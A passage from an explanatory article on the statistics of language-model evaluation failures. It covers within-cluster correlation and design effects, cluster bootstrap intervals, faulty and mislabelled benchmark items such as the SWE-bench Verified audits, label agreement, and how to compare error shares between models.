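Statisticians call a group of related questions or attempts a *cluster*. The information lost to clustering depends on the cluster's size, m, and its *within-cluster correlation*, ρ, which measures how strongly results in the same cluster agree. Results are independent when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 the model fails either every question in a cluster or none. If a model has a 12% error rate and ρ is 0.5, it has a 56% chance of failing a question if it failed another from the same template, and a 6% chance if it got the other one right.

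The variance of the number of failures in a cluster includes a term for each question and a term for each pair. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the result for repeated attempts at one question, and it works the same way for related questions. If the error rate is p, each of the m questions adds p(1 − p). Each of the m(m − 1) pairs, counted in both orders, adds ρp(1 − p). The total is

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

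If the questions were independent, the variance would be just the part before the square brackets. The part inside, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Here m is the number of questions in a cluster, including those the model got right.

With five questions per template and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 24 failures then count roughly as 24 / 3 = 8 independent failures. If geometry's error share stays at 42%, using 8 instead of 24 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for the factor from 1.2–3.1 to about 0.8–3.6, which includes 1.

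*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of a reduced sample size a "first-order heuristic", because the design effect corrects the variance but doesn't make the data behave exactly like eight independent failures. The calculation also assumes equal cluster sizes and the same ρ in every category. An alternative is to widen the interval based on the logarithm of the factor, which gives about 1.0 to 4.4.

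An analyst can estimate ρ by dividing the variance between clusters by the total variance. It's best to do this within each category, because a real weakness in geometry would otherwise make the geometry templates look more alike and inflate the correction. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the design effect for one comparison was 3.83 within groups and 5.35 on the pooled data.

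### How much do related questions agree?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation and compared them with ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

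Templates can produce even stronger agreement than translations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its design effect is about 40, so several thousand questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. At that ρ, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

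Tasks that share files can be much less alike. SWE-bench Verified draws 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.03. But a small ρ can still matter when clusters are large. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. If MGSM failures are broken down by language, every problem appears once in each category, so an unusually hard problem adds failures to all of them and doesn't make one language look worse. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about models that answer the same prompts, where applying the design effect would correct in the wrong direction. The design effect suits categories that contain whole clusters, as geometry does.

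### Failing the same question twice

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model repeats an error when the details change. It has 47 questions that a loan officer might ask about an applicant's bank statements and mortgage application. Each question comes with four sets of invented documents, two for each kind of answer, such as yes and no. The researchers could therefore check whether a model that failed one version also failed the other version with the same kind of answer.

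They ran each model three times, for a total of 564 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 129 errors. It got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time after getting the first wrong and 7.1% after getting the first right, so a second error was 10.7 times as likely after a first error. The last column of this table gives an estimate of ρ, which is the first percentage minus the second.

| Model | Errors | Second wrong after first wrong | Second wrong after first right | Risk ratio | Approximate ρ |
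|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 129 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 274 | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 124 | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 382 | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 | 0.58 |

Gemini has the highest risk ratio partly because it makes few errors. Claude's errors are slightly more clustered than Gemini's when measured by ρ, which is used to calculate the design effect.

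The 129 errors provide much less evidence than 129 independent errors would, because each pair of versions produced six attempts, two in each of three runs. If a ρ of 0.69 applied to all six, the design effect would be 4.4 and the 129 errors would count as about 29 independent ones. The effective number may be even lower, because a model's results probably agree more when it is given the same documents again than when it is given new ones.

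Clustering also affects the benchmark's failure breakdown. To produce it, the researchers read 36 of Gemini's errors on questions that ask for a list of transactions. They attributed 12 to misclassified transactions and 10 to values the model failed to match correctly. Only 27 questions ask for such a list, so some of the 36 errors must share a question. A single question the model misinterpreted could account for four of them, enough to reverse the order of the two categories.

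Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance, but the risk ratio alone doesn't show this. Suppose a model guesses on a quarter of the questions, getting each version wrong half the time, and always answers the rest correctly. It would get the second version wrong 50% of the time after a first error and 7% of the time after a first success, a ratio of 7 without any false beliefs. Differences in difficulty alone can make errors cluster. Under either explanation, the errors aren't independent and shouldn't be counted as if they were.

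Combining several models' failures in one breakdown causes the same problem, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Who Gets Named*, 2,400 answers to shared prompts had a design effect of 5.9, so they counted as about 407 independent answers. A breakdown that pools models should therefore show how many different questions each category's failures come from.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

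Miller's method doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. Write s for the score on a question (1 if right, 0 if wrong), s̄ for the average score and n for the number of questions. The clustered standard error is

√(ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster, counted in both orders. When both scores in a pair are above average or both are below it, the product is positive and the standard error grows. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies this and related methods directly to benchmark results.

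The formula is for an average score, and an overrepresentation factor is a ratio. The *cluster bootstrap* works for either. For the invented test with 40 templates, the steps are:

1. Draw eight geometry templates at random from the eight on the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 32 templates from the other subjects in the same way.
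3. For every template drawn, include all its questions and all the attempts at them, both right and wrong.
4. Calculate geometry's factor from these results.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the factors is the interval.

If the questions are unrelated but the model attempted each one several times, the analyst draws questions instead of templates. Drawing individual attempts would wrongly treat them as independent, which the method is meant to avoid.

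In a 2026 simulation, the job-search company Indeed tested this method on 200 questions with five runs each. Its intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. A version that also resampled the runs within each question produced intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Using only the most common answer to each question failed completely, because that answer is right more often than a single attempt.

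The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu measured how often its 95% intervals contained the true score:

| Clusters in the sample | Questions per cluster | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
| 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| 4 software projects | 10 | 82% |
| 2 software projects | 20 | 53% |
| 1 software project | 40 | 0% |

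With only one project, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. Geometry's eight templates are also too few. If all ten geometry failures come from two of them, about one resample in ten will contain neither and give a factor of 0.

Miller's clustered standard errors have a similar weakness. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them were too narrow on small tests. In their simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size.

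You can also estimate ρ from other results, such as earlier models' scores on the same benchmark. Qiu multiplied the width of ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated this way. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time, even for a single software project. However, ρ differs between models, so an estimate from earlier ones is only a guide.

### A breakdown that allows for clustering

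*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report clustered failures. Two Qwen3 models attempted 35,854 mathematics problems, usually four times each. The smaller model got 28,699 attempts wrong. The researchers labelled a wrong attempt a "capability gap" if the model had almost no chance of reaching the right answer from any point they tested, including the start.

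They report capability gaps as a share of the wrong attempts in each topic, with the number of problems and a 95% interval. To get the intervals, they resampled problems and kept all the attempts at each problem together. Three of the 16 topics are:

| Topic | Smaller model: problems | Smaller model: share | Larger model: problems | Larger model: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete mathematics | 890 | 60% (57% to 63%) | 801 | 60% (56% to 63%) |
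| Number theory | 424 | 50% (45% to 54%) | 405 | 47% (42% to 51%) |
| Algebra (from an older dataset) | 18 | 88% (76% to 97%) | 16 | 68% (49% to 84%) |

Algebra has the highest share of any topic for the smaller model, but the small problem count and wide interval show that the evidence is limited. With only 18 clusters, even that interval may be too narrow. An appendix explains what each bootstrap in the paper resampled, including the few exceptions that resampled attempts.

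### More runs or more questions?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs of the same questions prediction noise, and the variation between sets of questions data noise. For N independent questions with k runs each, they combine as follows:

variance of the error rate = (variance between questions + variance within questions / k) / N

Running each question more times reduces only the variance within questions, while adding questions also reduces the variance between them. The model in the earlier example always fails eight of the 40 geometry questions and fails another four half the time. Averaging over unlimited runs would lower its standard deviation on a new set of 40 questions only from 2.7 failures to 2.5.

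Extra runs help more when a model's answers vary between runs. Indeed compared two ways of prompting models on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. For a model whose results hardly changed between runs (ρ = 0.89), five runs narrowed the interval to 97% of its original width. For another model, whose small difference between prompts was mostly due to chance (ρ = 0.02), five runs narrowed it to 46%. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, which also provide an estimate of ρ.

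Counting every run as new data can make the interval too narrow. Five runs of the invented test might produce 120 failures, 50 of them on geometry. An ordinary Wilson interval would then put the factor between 1.7 and 2.5. But if the model failed the same 24 questions every time, the extra runs added no information and the interval should still be 1.2 to 3.1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, avoids this by averaging 30 runs of each of its 225 scenarios before the analysis. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

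Some testers try to make repeated runs agree by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In his example, a model's chances of getting each true-or-false question right are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0% or 100% and the variance between questions triples.

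More runs also can't reveal that a question's official answer is wrong. A model that consistently gives the right answer to such a question will be marked wrong every time, so five runs will produce five false failures instead of one.

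## Can wrong labels or faulty questions produce the pattern?

Wrong labels or faulty questions can produce the pattern because, with only 24 failures, a few mistakes can change the breakdown substantially. Two wrong labels would greatly weaken the evidence about geometry, and eight faulty questions could account for nearly all of the excess.

Suppose two of the invented model's ten geometry failures are mislabeled, perhaps because one is an algebra problem that mentions a triangle. Correcting the labels leaves geometry with 8 of the 24 failures and 38 of the 200 questions, and its factor falls from 2.08 to 1.75. The Wilson interval changes from 1.2 to 3.1 to a range of 0.95 to 2.8, which includes 1.

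A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong labels, because its calculation allows for chance variation in the questions and answers but treats every label as correct. A longer test wouldn't fix this. If the same proportion of labels were wrong on a test ten times as long, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the wrong factor.

Correcting labels only among the failures can also mislead, so anyone who checks the labels has to check them on the questions the model got right as well. Suppose six of the 30 geometry questions that the model got right are mislabelled too. Geometry then has 8 of the 24 failures and 32 of the 200 questions, and the factor is 2.08 again.

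### Failures that fit several categories

Subject labels are fairly easy to check, but failure-mode labels are harder because one failure often fits several modes. Beesetty (2026) set out to measure a single failure mode in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* and ended up studying how unreliable the measurement was.

Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were failures. The judge, a language model called Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the reference answer and quoted any evidence it found for each failure mode. Beesetty wanted to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misapplies it. Another failure mode was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right and a later error spreads through the rest of the solution.

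A model that mentions a discount in its first step and leaves it out in its fourth arguably fits the definitions of both Collapse and Drift. The judge found evidence for more than one mode in 775 failures (50.1%), and in 761 of these the modes were Collapse and Drift. To give each failure one label, a program checked the modes in a fixed order and stopped at the first with any evidence. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models when the program checked it first, and Drift was the most common for eleven when the program checked Drift first. Across the six possible orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26% to 76%, although the answers and the judge's evidence stayed the same.

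Reporting the share of failures with *any* evidence of Collapse avoids this problem, since that share is 76% in every order. The percentages for the different modes then add up to more than 100%, so they don't fit in a pie chart. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues instead handle overlaps by labelling the first major error. That rule is reasonable, but a different one could change the shares.

### Do two readers choose the same label?

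Beesetty also had native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the answers. They judged 142 of these to be wrong, and for each one they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. This table compares their labels with the judge's:

| | People: Collapse | People: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
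| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The people and the judge agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Some of that agreement is luck. The judge chose Collapse 66.2% of the time and the people 36.6%, so if they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 45.7% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

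Kappa here is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Who is compared | What they judged | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the judge | Is the answer correct? | 178 | 0.93 |
| People and the judge | Is it Collapse? | 142 | 0.09 |
| First and second group of people | Is it Collapse? | 121 | 0.66 |
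| Second group and the judge, using the people's instructions | Is it Collapse? | 106 | 0.64 |

The 0.09 alone could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to use, or that the judge used it differently from everyone else. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the 142 answers again, without seeing the earlier labels. The second group marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly consistently.

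Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the people had received, word for word. On the 106 answers that both it and the second group labelled clearly, their kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The judge's original instructions defined Collapse more broadly, covering details that the model "noticed or invented", and told the judge to look for evidence of every failure mode. The people had answered one yes-or-no question and seen an example. Beesetty can't say which difference mattered most, but the low agreement came largely from the instructions, not the judge model.

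### Two missing spots

Part of the disagreement also came from translations that left out a detail. In one pair of problems, Ibrahim has dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", and the question asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations don't mention the spots on Ibrahim's puppies. The reference answer of 89% (801 of 900) still counts all 702 of his puppies as spotted, but the translated text supports only 11% (99 of 900).

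All twelve models scored 0% on these problems in both languages. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample as Collapse, while the first group of people labelled 4 that way and the second labelled 8. A breakdown by language would show Bengali and Chinese as weaknesses, and a breakdown by failure mode would show a lot of Collapse, but both results would reflect the translations. Across the whole sample, the judge labelled Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group did, but only 1.17 times as often without this pair of problems.

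Comparing the numbers in each translation catches some of these faults. It caught a Chinese problem that described every apartment as vacant instead of eight in each complex, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. It couldn't catch the missing spots because all the numbers were still there.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure-mode rates between models:

1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories, and see whether the most common one changes.
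2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample, including the hard cases.
4. If the judge and the people disagree mostly in one direction, read the questions responsible.

The study is small. Its problems come from only eight underlying structures, and it tests the reliability of one category. Each language had one reviewer per group, with Beesetty reviewing Telugu in the first group. The judge was also one of the twelve models, so it graded some of its own answers. Both groups of people saw the same example, which may have made them agree more. Poor agreement on individual answers doesn't prove that a category's overall share is wrong, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. Here most didn't, since 56 went in one direction and 14 in the other.

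### Why faulty questions gather among the failures

A question is faulty if its official answer is wrong, if it leaves out necessary information, or if it has several defensible answers and the scoring rule accepts only one. A strong model answers most sound questions correctly, so few of them appear among its failures. It may also answer a question correctly when the official answer is wrong, but the grader will mark it wrong. As models improve, faulty questions therefore make up a larger share of the failures.

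As with any category, the faulty questions' share of the failures is their share of the benchmark multiplied by their overrepresentation factor. Suppose eight of the 200 questions on the invented test (4%) are faulty, and the model fails all of them. Its overall error rate is 12%, so the faulty questions make up 4% × (100% / 12%) = 33% of its failures, or 8 of 24. A better model that failed the same eight questions but only two sound ones would have ten failures, 80% of them on faulty questions.

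In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) uses this calculation to study ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, and according to the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. The original labels were wrong for 28% of the images that one older classifier got wrong, and for 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Many researchers build harder benchmarks by keeping the questions that current models fail, which collects faulty questions along with hard ones.

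Faulty questions can also produce a pattern by subject if they are concentrated in one subject. Suppose seven of the eight faulty questions on the invented test are about geometry, perhaps because converting the test to text removed their diagrams. Removing all eight leaves 192 questions, including 33 on geometry, and 16 failures, including three on geometry. Geometry now accounts for 18.8% of the failures and 17.2% of the questions, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.09.

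Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the original excess of geometry failures, but the excess came from faulty questions rather than from the model. Removing those questions doesn't prove that the model is average at geometry, because with three of the remaining 16 failures in geometry, the Wilson interval for the overrepresentation factor is 0.4 to 2.5.

Some breakdowns show faulty questions separately. *KLEAR* (2026), which tests models in Korean, sorts 5,808 incorrect responses by type and puts 342 of them, or 6%, in a category for defective questions. Readers can exclude those responses before drawing conclusions about the model.

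### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, shows how common faults can be among the questions models fail. Each task describes a problem in a program that the model has to fix. The fix must pass all of the grader's tests, which the model hasn't seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, 27.6% of the set. They were the tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

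| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular details of implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

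OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed, or 59.4%, but that rate shouldn't be applied to all 500 tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 because a model often failed them, and flawed tests are one reason models fail. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because models sometimes solve flawed tasks too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model had seen relevant material in training.

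Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that OpenAI's sample is informative about how tasks go wrong, but that estimating how many do would take a representative sample.

### Later audits

OpenAI had recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter screened all the tasks and flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. These counts are 27% and 34% of the whole benchmark, so they are much closer to a benchmark-wide rate than the 59.4% is, although they leave out any broken tasks the filter didn't flag. Another audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post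 *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks with tests so weak that a model can pass them without solving the problem.

The most extreme result comes from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined 502 questions from four benchmarks, on which the original graders had rejected 250 of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students reviewed all 250:

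| Source of the apparent failure | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 38% |
| Mistake by the model | 12 | 5% |

One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Breaking down these 250 failures by topic would have shown almost nothing about what is difficult for the model.

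The way the researchers selected questions raised the proportion of faulty ones. The model had failed 154 of the 250 questions five times in a row, and such persistent failures are especially likely to come from faulty questions. The reviewers' labels were also uncertain. Two reviewers read 196 of the answers and agreed on the label for 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest.

### Wrong answers that the grader accepts

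Ansari and colleagues didn't review the 252 answers that the graders had accepted. An audit that checks only failures can remove some from the count, but it misses any wrong answers that the graders accepted, so it makes the model look better.

Tests can wrongly label many solutions as correct. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 solutions by 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (20%) of the solutions and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 solutions that couldn't handle a non-text password had passed because the original tests tried only text passwords. Stronger tests can also be wrong. The researchers had to correct theirs in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were too closely tied to the reference solution.

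METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a similar check by people. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the software projects to review AI-written solutions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written solutions that the projects had originally adopted. Some of these rejections were about code quality, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the solution didn't work.

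The maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model repeatedly failed and asked whether the tests were fair, whereas METR asked whether particular solutions were good enough. Both findings can hold, since a model can write a bad solution to a task that also has unfair tests. METR's sample is also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

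Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, audited SWE-Bench Pro's graders and found that they had given the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Checking a random sample of all tasks, both passed and failed, can reveal correct solutions marked as failures as well as incorrect ones marked as passes.

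*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model to flag suspicious questions, then checks both flagged questions and a comparison group of unflagged ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Without the 3% figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the flagged questions were worse than the rest.

The invented model could still be weak at geometry if some of its wrong answers were accepted as correct. Removing the eight faulty questions leaves geometry with three failures and 30 accepted answers. If six of those 30 were wrong, geometry would have 9 of 22 failures, and its factor would be 2.4.

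A small spot check could easily miss errors like these. If 11 of the 176 accepted answers on the original test were wrong, a random check of 40 would miss all 11 about 5% of the time and would find only 2.5 on average. With a test of 200 questions, it's better to check every question and answer, without telling the reviewers which ones the grader marked wrong.

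## How should the breakdowns of two models be compared?

It's best to compare error rates before error shares. The shares in a breakdown add up to 100%, so one model can have a larger share of geometry errors than the other just because it makes fewer errors in everything else. If both models answered the same questions, it also helps to compare them question by question.

### Shares that have to add up to 100%

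Suppose the invented model replaced an older one, which failed 60 of the same 200 questions, 15 of them on geometry.

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 60 | 24 |
| Geometry failures | 15 | 10 |
| Geometry's error share | 25% | 42% |
| Geometry's overrepresentation factor | 1.25 | 2.08 |
| Geometry's error rate | 37.5% | 25% |
| Other subjects' error rate | 28.1% | 8.75% |

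The newer model gets five more geometry questions right than the older one. Its geometry failures fell by a third, from 15 to 10, while its failures in other subjects fell by 69%, from 45 to 14. Geometry therefore makes up a larger share of the newer model's failures, and a reader who saw only the two pie charts might think the model had become worse at it. Geometry did improve more slowly than the other subjects, which may be a good reason to work on it.

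A category's share of failures rises whenever its failures fall by a smaller proportion than the total. If both models took the same test, the new-to-old ratio of a category's error rates equals the ratio of its shares times the ratio of the overall error rates. Geometry's share grew by a factor of 1.67, and the overall error rate fell from 30% to 12%, a ratio of 0.4. The product is 0.67, so the newer model fails geometry questions two thirds as often as the older one.

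Epidemiologists do a similar multiplication with causes of death. The *proportional mortality ratio* divides a cause's share of the deaths in one group, such as the workers in an industry, by its share in a comparison group. *An approach to adjust standardized mortality ratios for competing cause of death* points out that this ratio does not measure total mortality. Multiplying it by the ratio of the two groups' overall death rates, adjusted for factors such as age, gives a rough estimate of how much more often the workers die of that cause. Without that step, a group can have a larger share of deaths from a cause but a lower death rate from it. For example, accidents cause a larger share of deaths among young people than among the elderly, but the elderly have a higher death rate from accidents.

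Statisticians call data like these *compositional*. *Statistical Analysis of Metagenomics Data* describes the same problem in counts of microbes. A sequencing machine reads a limited number of DNA fragments per sample, so when one microbe becomes more abundant, the counts of some others must fall, even if their actual numbers haven't changed.

### Dividing by all attempts

One remedy is to divide each category's failures by all attempts, including the successful ones. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *XREPOTEST* for models that write unit tests, short programs that check whether a function in a larger piece of software works. They compared prompts containing little more than the function with prompts containing the whole file around it. They say that dividing by all attempts avoids cases in which "a reduction in error count paradoxically increases a category's share".

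That would have happened in their own data. This table shows GPT-5.2's results on functions written in PHP, a programming language, with the failures divided both ways:

| GPT-5.2 on PHP | All attempts: function only | All attempts: whole file | Failures: function only | Failures: whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent or misused functions and libraries | 47.1% | 38.1% | 51% | 49% |
| Wrong logic or wrong expected result | 35.1% | 31.1% | 38% | 40% |
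| Other failures | 10.2% | 8.7% | 11% | 11% |
| No failure | 7.6% | 22.1% | – | – |

When given the whole file, GPT-5.2 made fewer logic errors, but they were a slightly larger share of its failures. A reader who saw only a chart of those shares could have concluded that the extra information made its logic worse.

The drawback of dividing by all attempts is that the chart no longer shows the mix of failures directly. In the invented example, geometry failures are 5% of all questions for the newer model and other failures are 7%. A developer deciding what to fix next has to divide 5 by 12, the total, to find that geometry accounts for 42% of the remaining failures. The bars would also all be tiny for a very accurate model. For a question category, it's clearer to report its error rate along with the number of failures. But a failure mode has no set of questions of its own, so all attempts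 are usually the best denominator.

Even then, reducing one kind of failure can lead to more of another. In Rust, another of the programming languages tested, adding the whole file reduced nonexistent or misused functions from 48.1% to 36.1% of attempts, averaged over three models, but logic errors rose from 26.4% to 30.8%. A unit test that doesn't run can't give a wrong result, so fixing the first kind of problem exposes more of the second. Le and colleagues interpret the rise similarly. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with competing causes of death, since someone who dies of one disease can't die of another.

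### The APEX-Accounting breakdown

Comparing failure modes between models is harder still when only a few failures have labels. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies and compared the failures of the three best: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1.

Accounting experts read low-scoring runs and helped draw up a list of failure modes, with seven broad categories and 39 narrower ones. The experts also checked the scores by hand to confirm that the models had really made mistakes, and the team corrected any problems they found. Much of the effort went into this check, which many failure breakdowns lack. The team then sampled 74 low-scoring runs, and a language model gave each one a label. Adding up the narrower categories gives these counts:

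| Failure mode | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 (79%) | 21 (75%) | 13 (59%) |
| Information gathering | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 22 |
| 95% Wilson interval for reasoning | 60% to 91% | 57% to 87% | 39% to 77% |

Benchek and colleagues say the three models fail in very similar ways, but call Muse Spark "the outlier". Information gathering and following instructions together account for eight of its 22 failures (36%), compared with four of 24 (17%) for Claude and six of 28 (21%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

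For reasoning failures, Fisher's exact test comparing Claude's 19 of 24 with Muse Spark's 13 of 22 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.20, so the difference could easily be luck. Comparing Muse Spark's eight of 22 with the other two models' combined ten of 52 gives a p-value of 0.14, which is too low because the analyst would be picking out Muse Spark after seeing which model looked different.

The paper tests the gaps between the models' overall scores, and 34 of the 36 remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It reports no such test for the failure modes. The failure-mode breakdowns are based on far fewer observations. Detecting a true difference between 79% and 59% with 80% power would require about 80 labelled failures per model.

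The labels add uncertainty that the p-values don't include. The paper reports that the language model used for scoring agreed with experts on 97.1% of grading decisions, but gives no similar figure for the failure labels. Labelling decisions can be close. In one run, Muse Spark didn't open a document containing a crucial authorisation, then drew the wrong conclusion from a zero balance. The paper classes this primarily as an information-gathering failure and secondarily as a reasoning failure. If four of the nine Muse Spark failures not labelled as reasoning had been given that label, its share of reasoning failures would be 77%, almost the same as Claude's.

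Reasoning failures are the largest group in each sample. For Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead over the next category is too large to plausibly be due to chance. For Muse Spark, the lead is 13 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time if the two categories were equally common. Some of the lead comes from the broad definition of "reasoning", which covers 11 of the 39 narrower failure modes, including choosing the wrong way to filter or combine data.

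These results also come from a sample of low-scoring runs. The three models made 3,840 runs in total and got full marks on fewer than one in ten, so the 74 runs in the sample are about 2% of those that fell short. However, Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, says in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that the analysis covers "every failed run".

### Overlapping intervals

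The intervals for Claude and Muse Spark overlap between 60% and 77%, but this doesn't show that the difference is insignificant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) gives an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet the p-value for the difference is 0.03.

This is because two independent estimates rarely both have large chance errors in the directions that would close the gap. In the example, the estimates are 3 and 12, with standard errors of 1 and 4. The intervals overlap unless the estimates are at least 1.96 × (1 + 4) = 9.8 apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √(1² + 4²) = 4.1, so a difference of 8.1 is enough for significance. The actual difference of 9 is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

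Two shortcuts work if the intervals and the test use the same assumptions. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, and it isn't significant if either interval contains the other group's estimate. Neither shortcut applies to Claude and Muse Spark. Their intervals overlap, but Claude's estimate of 79% is above Muse Spark's upper limit of 77%, and Muse Spark's estimate of 59.1% is just below Claude's lower limit of 59.5%.

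It's better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval of −6 to 43 percentage points, so the two models could have the same share of reasoning failures, or Claude's share could be much higher. People often skip this step. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists misreading overlapping intervals among the habits that researchers in those fields should drop.

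### Comparing models on the same questions

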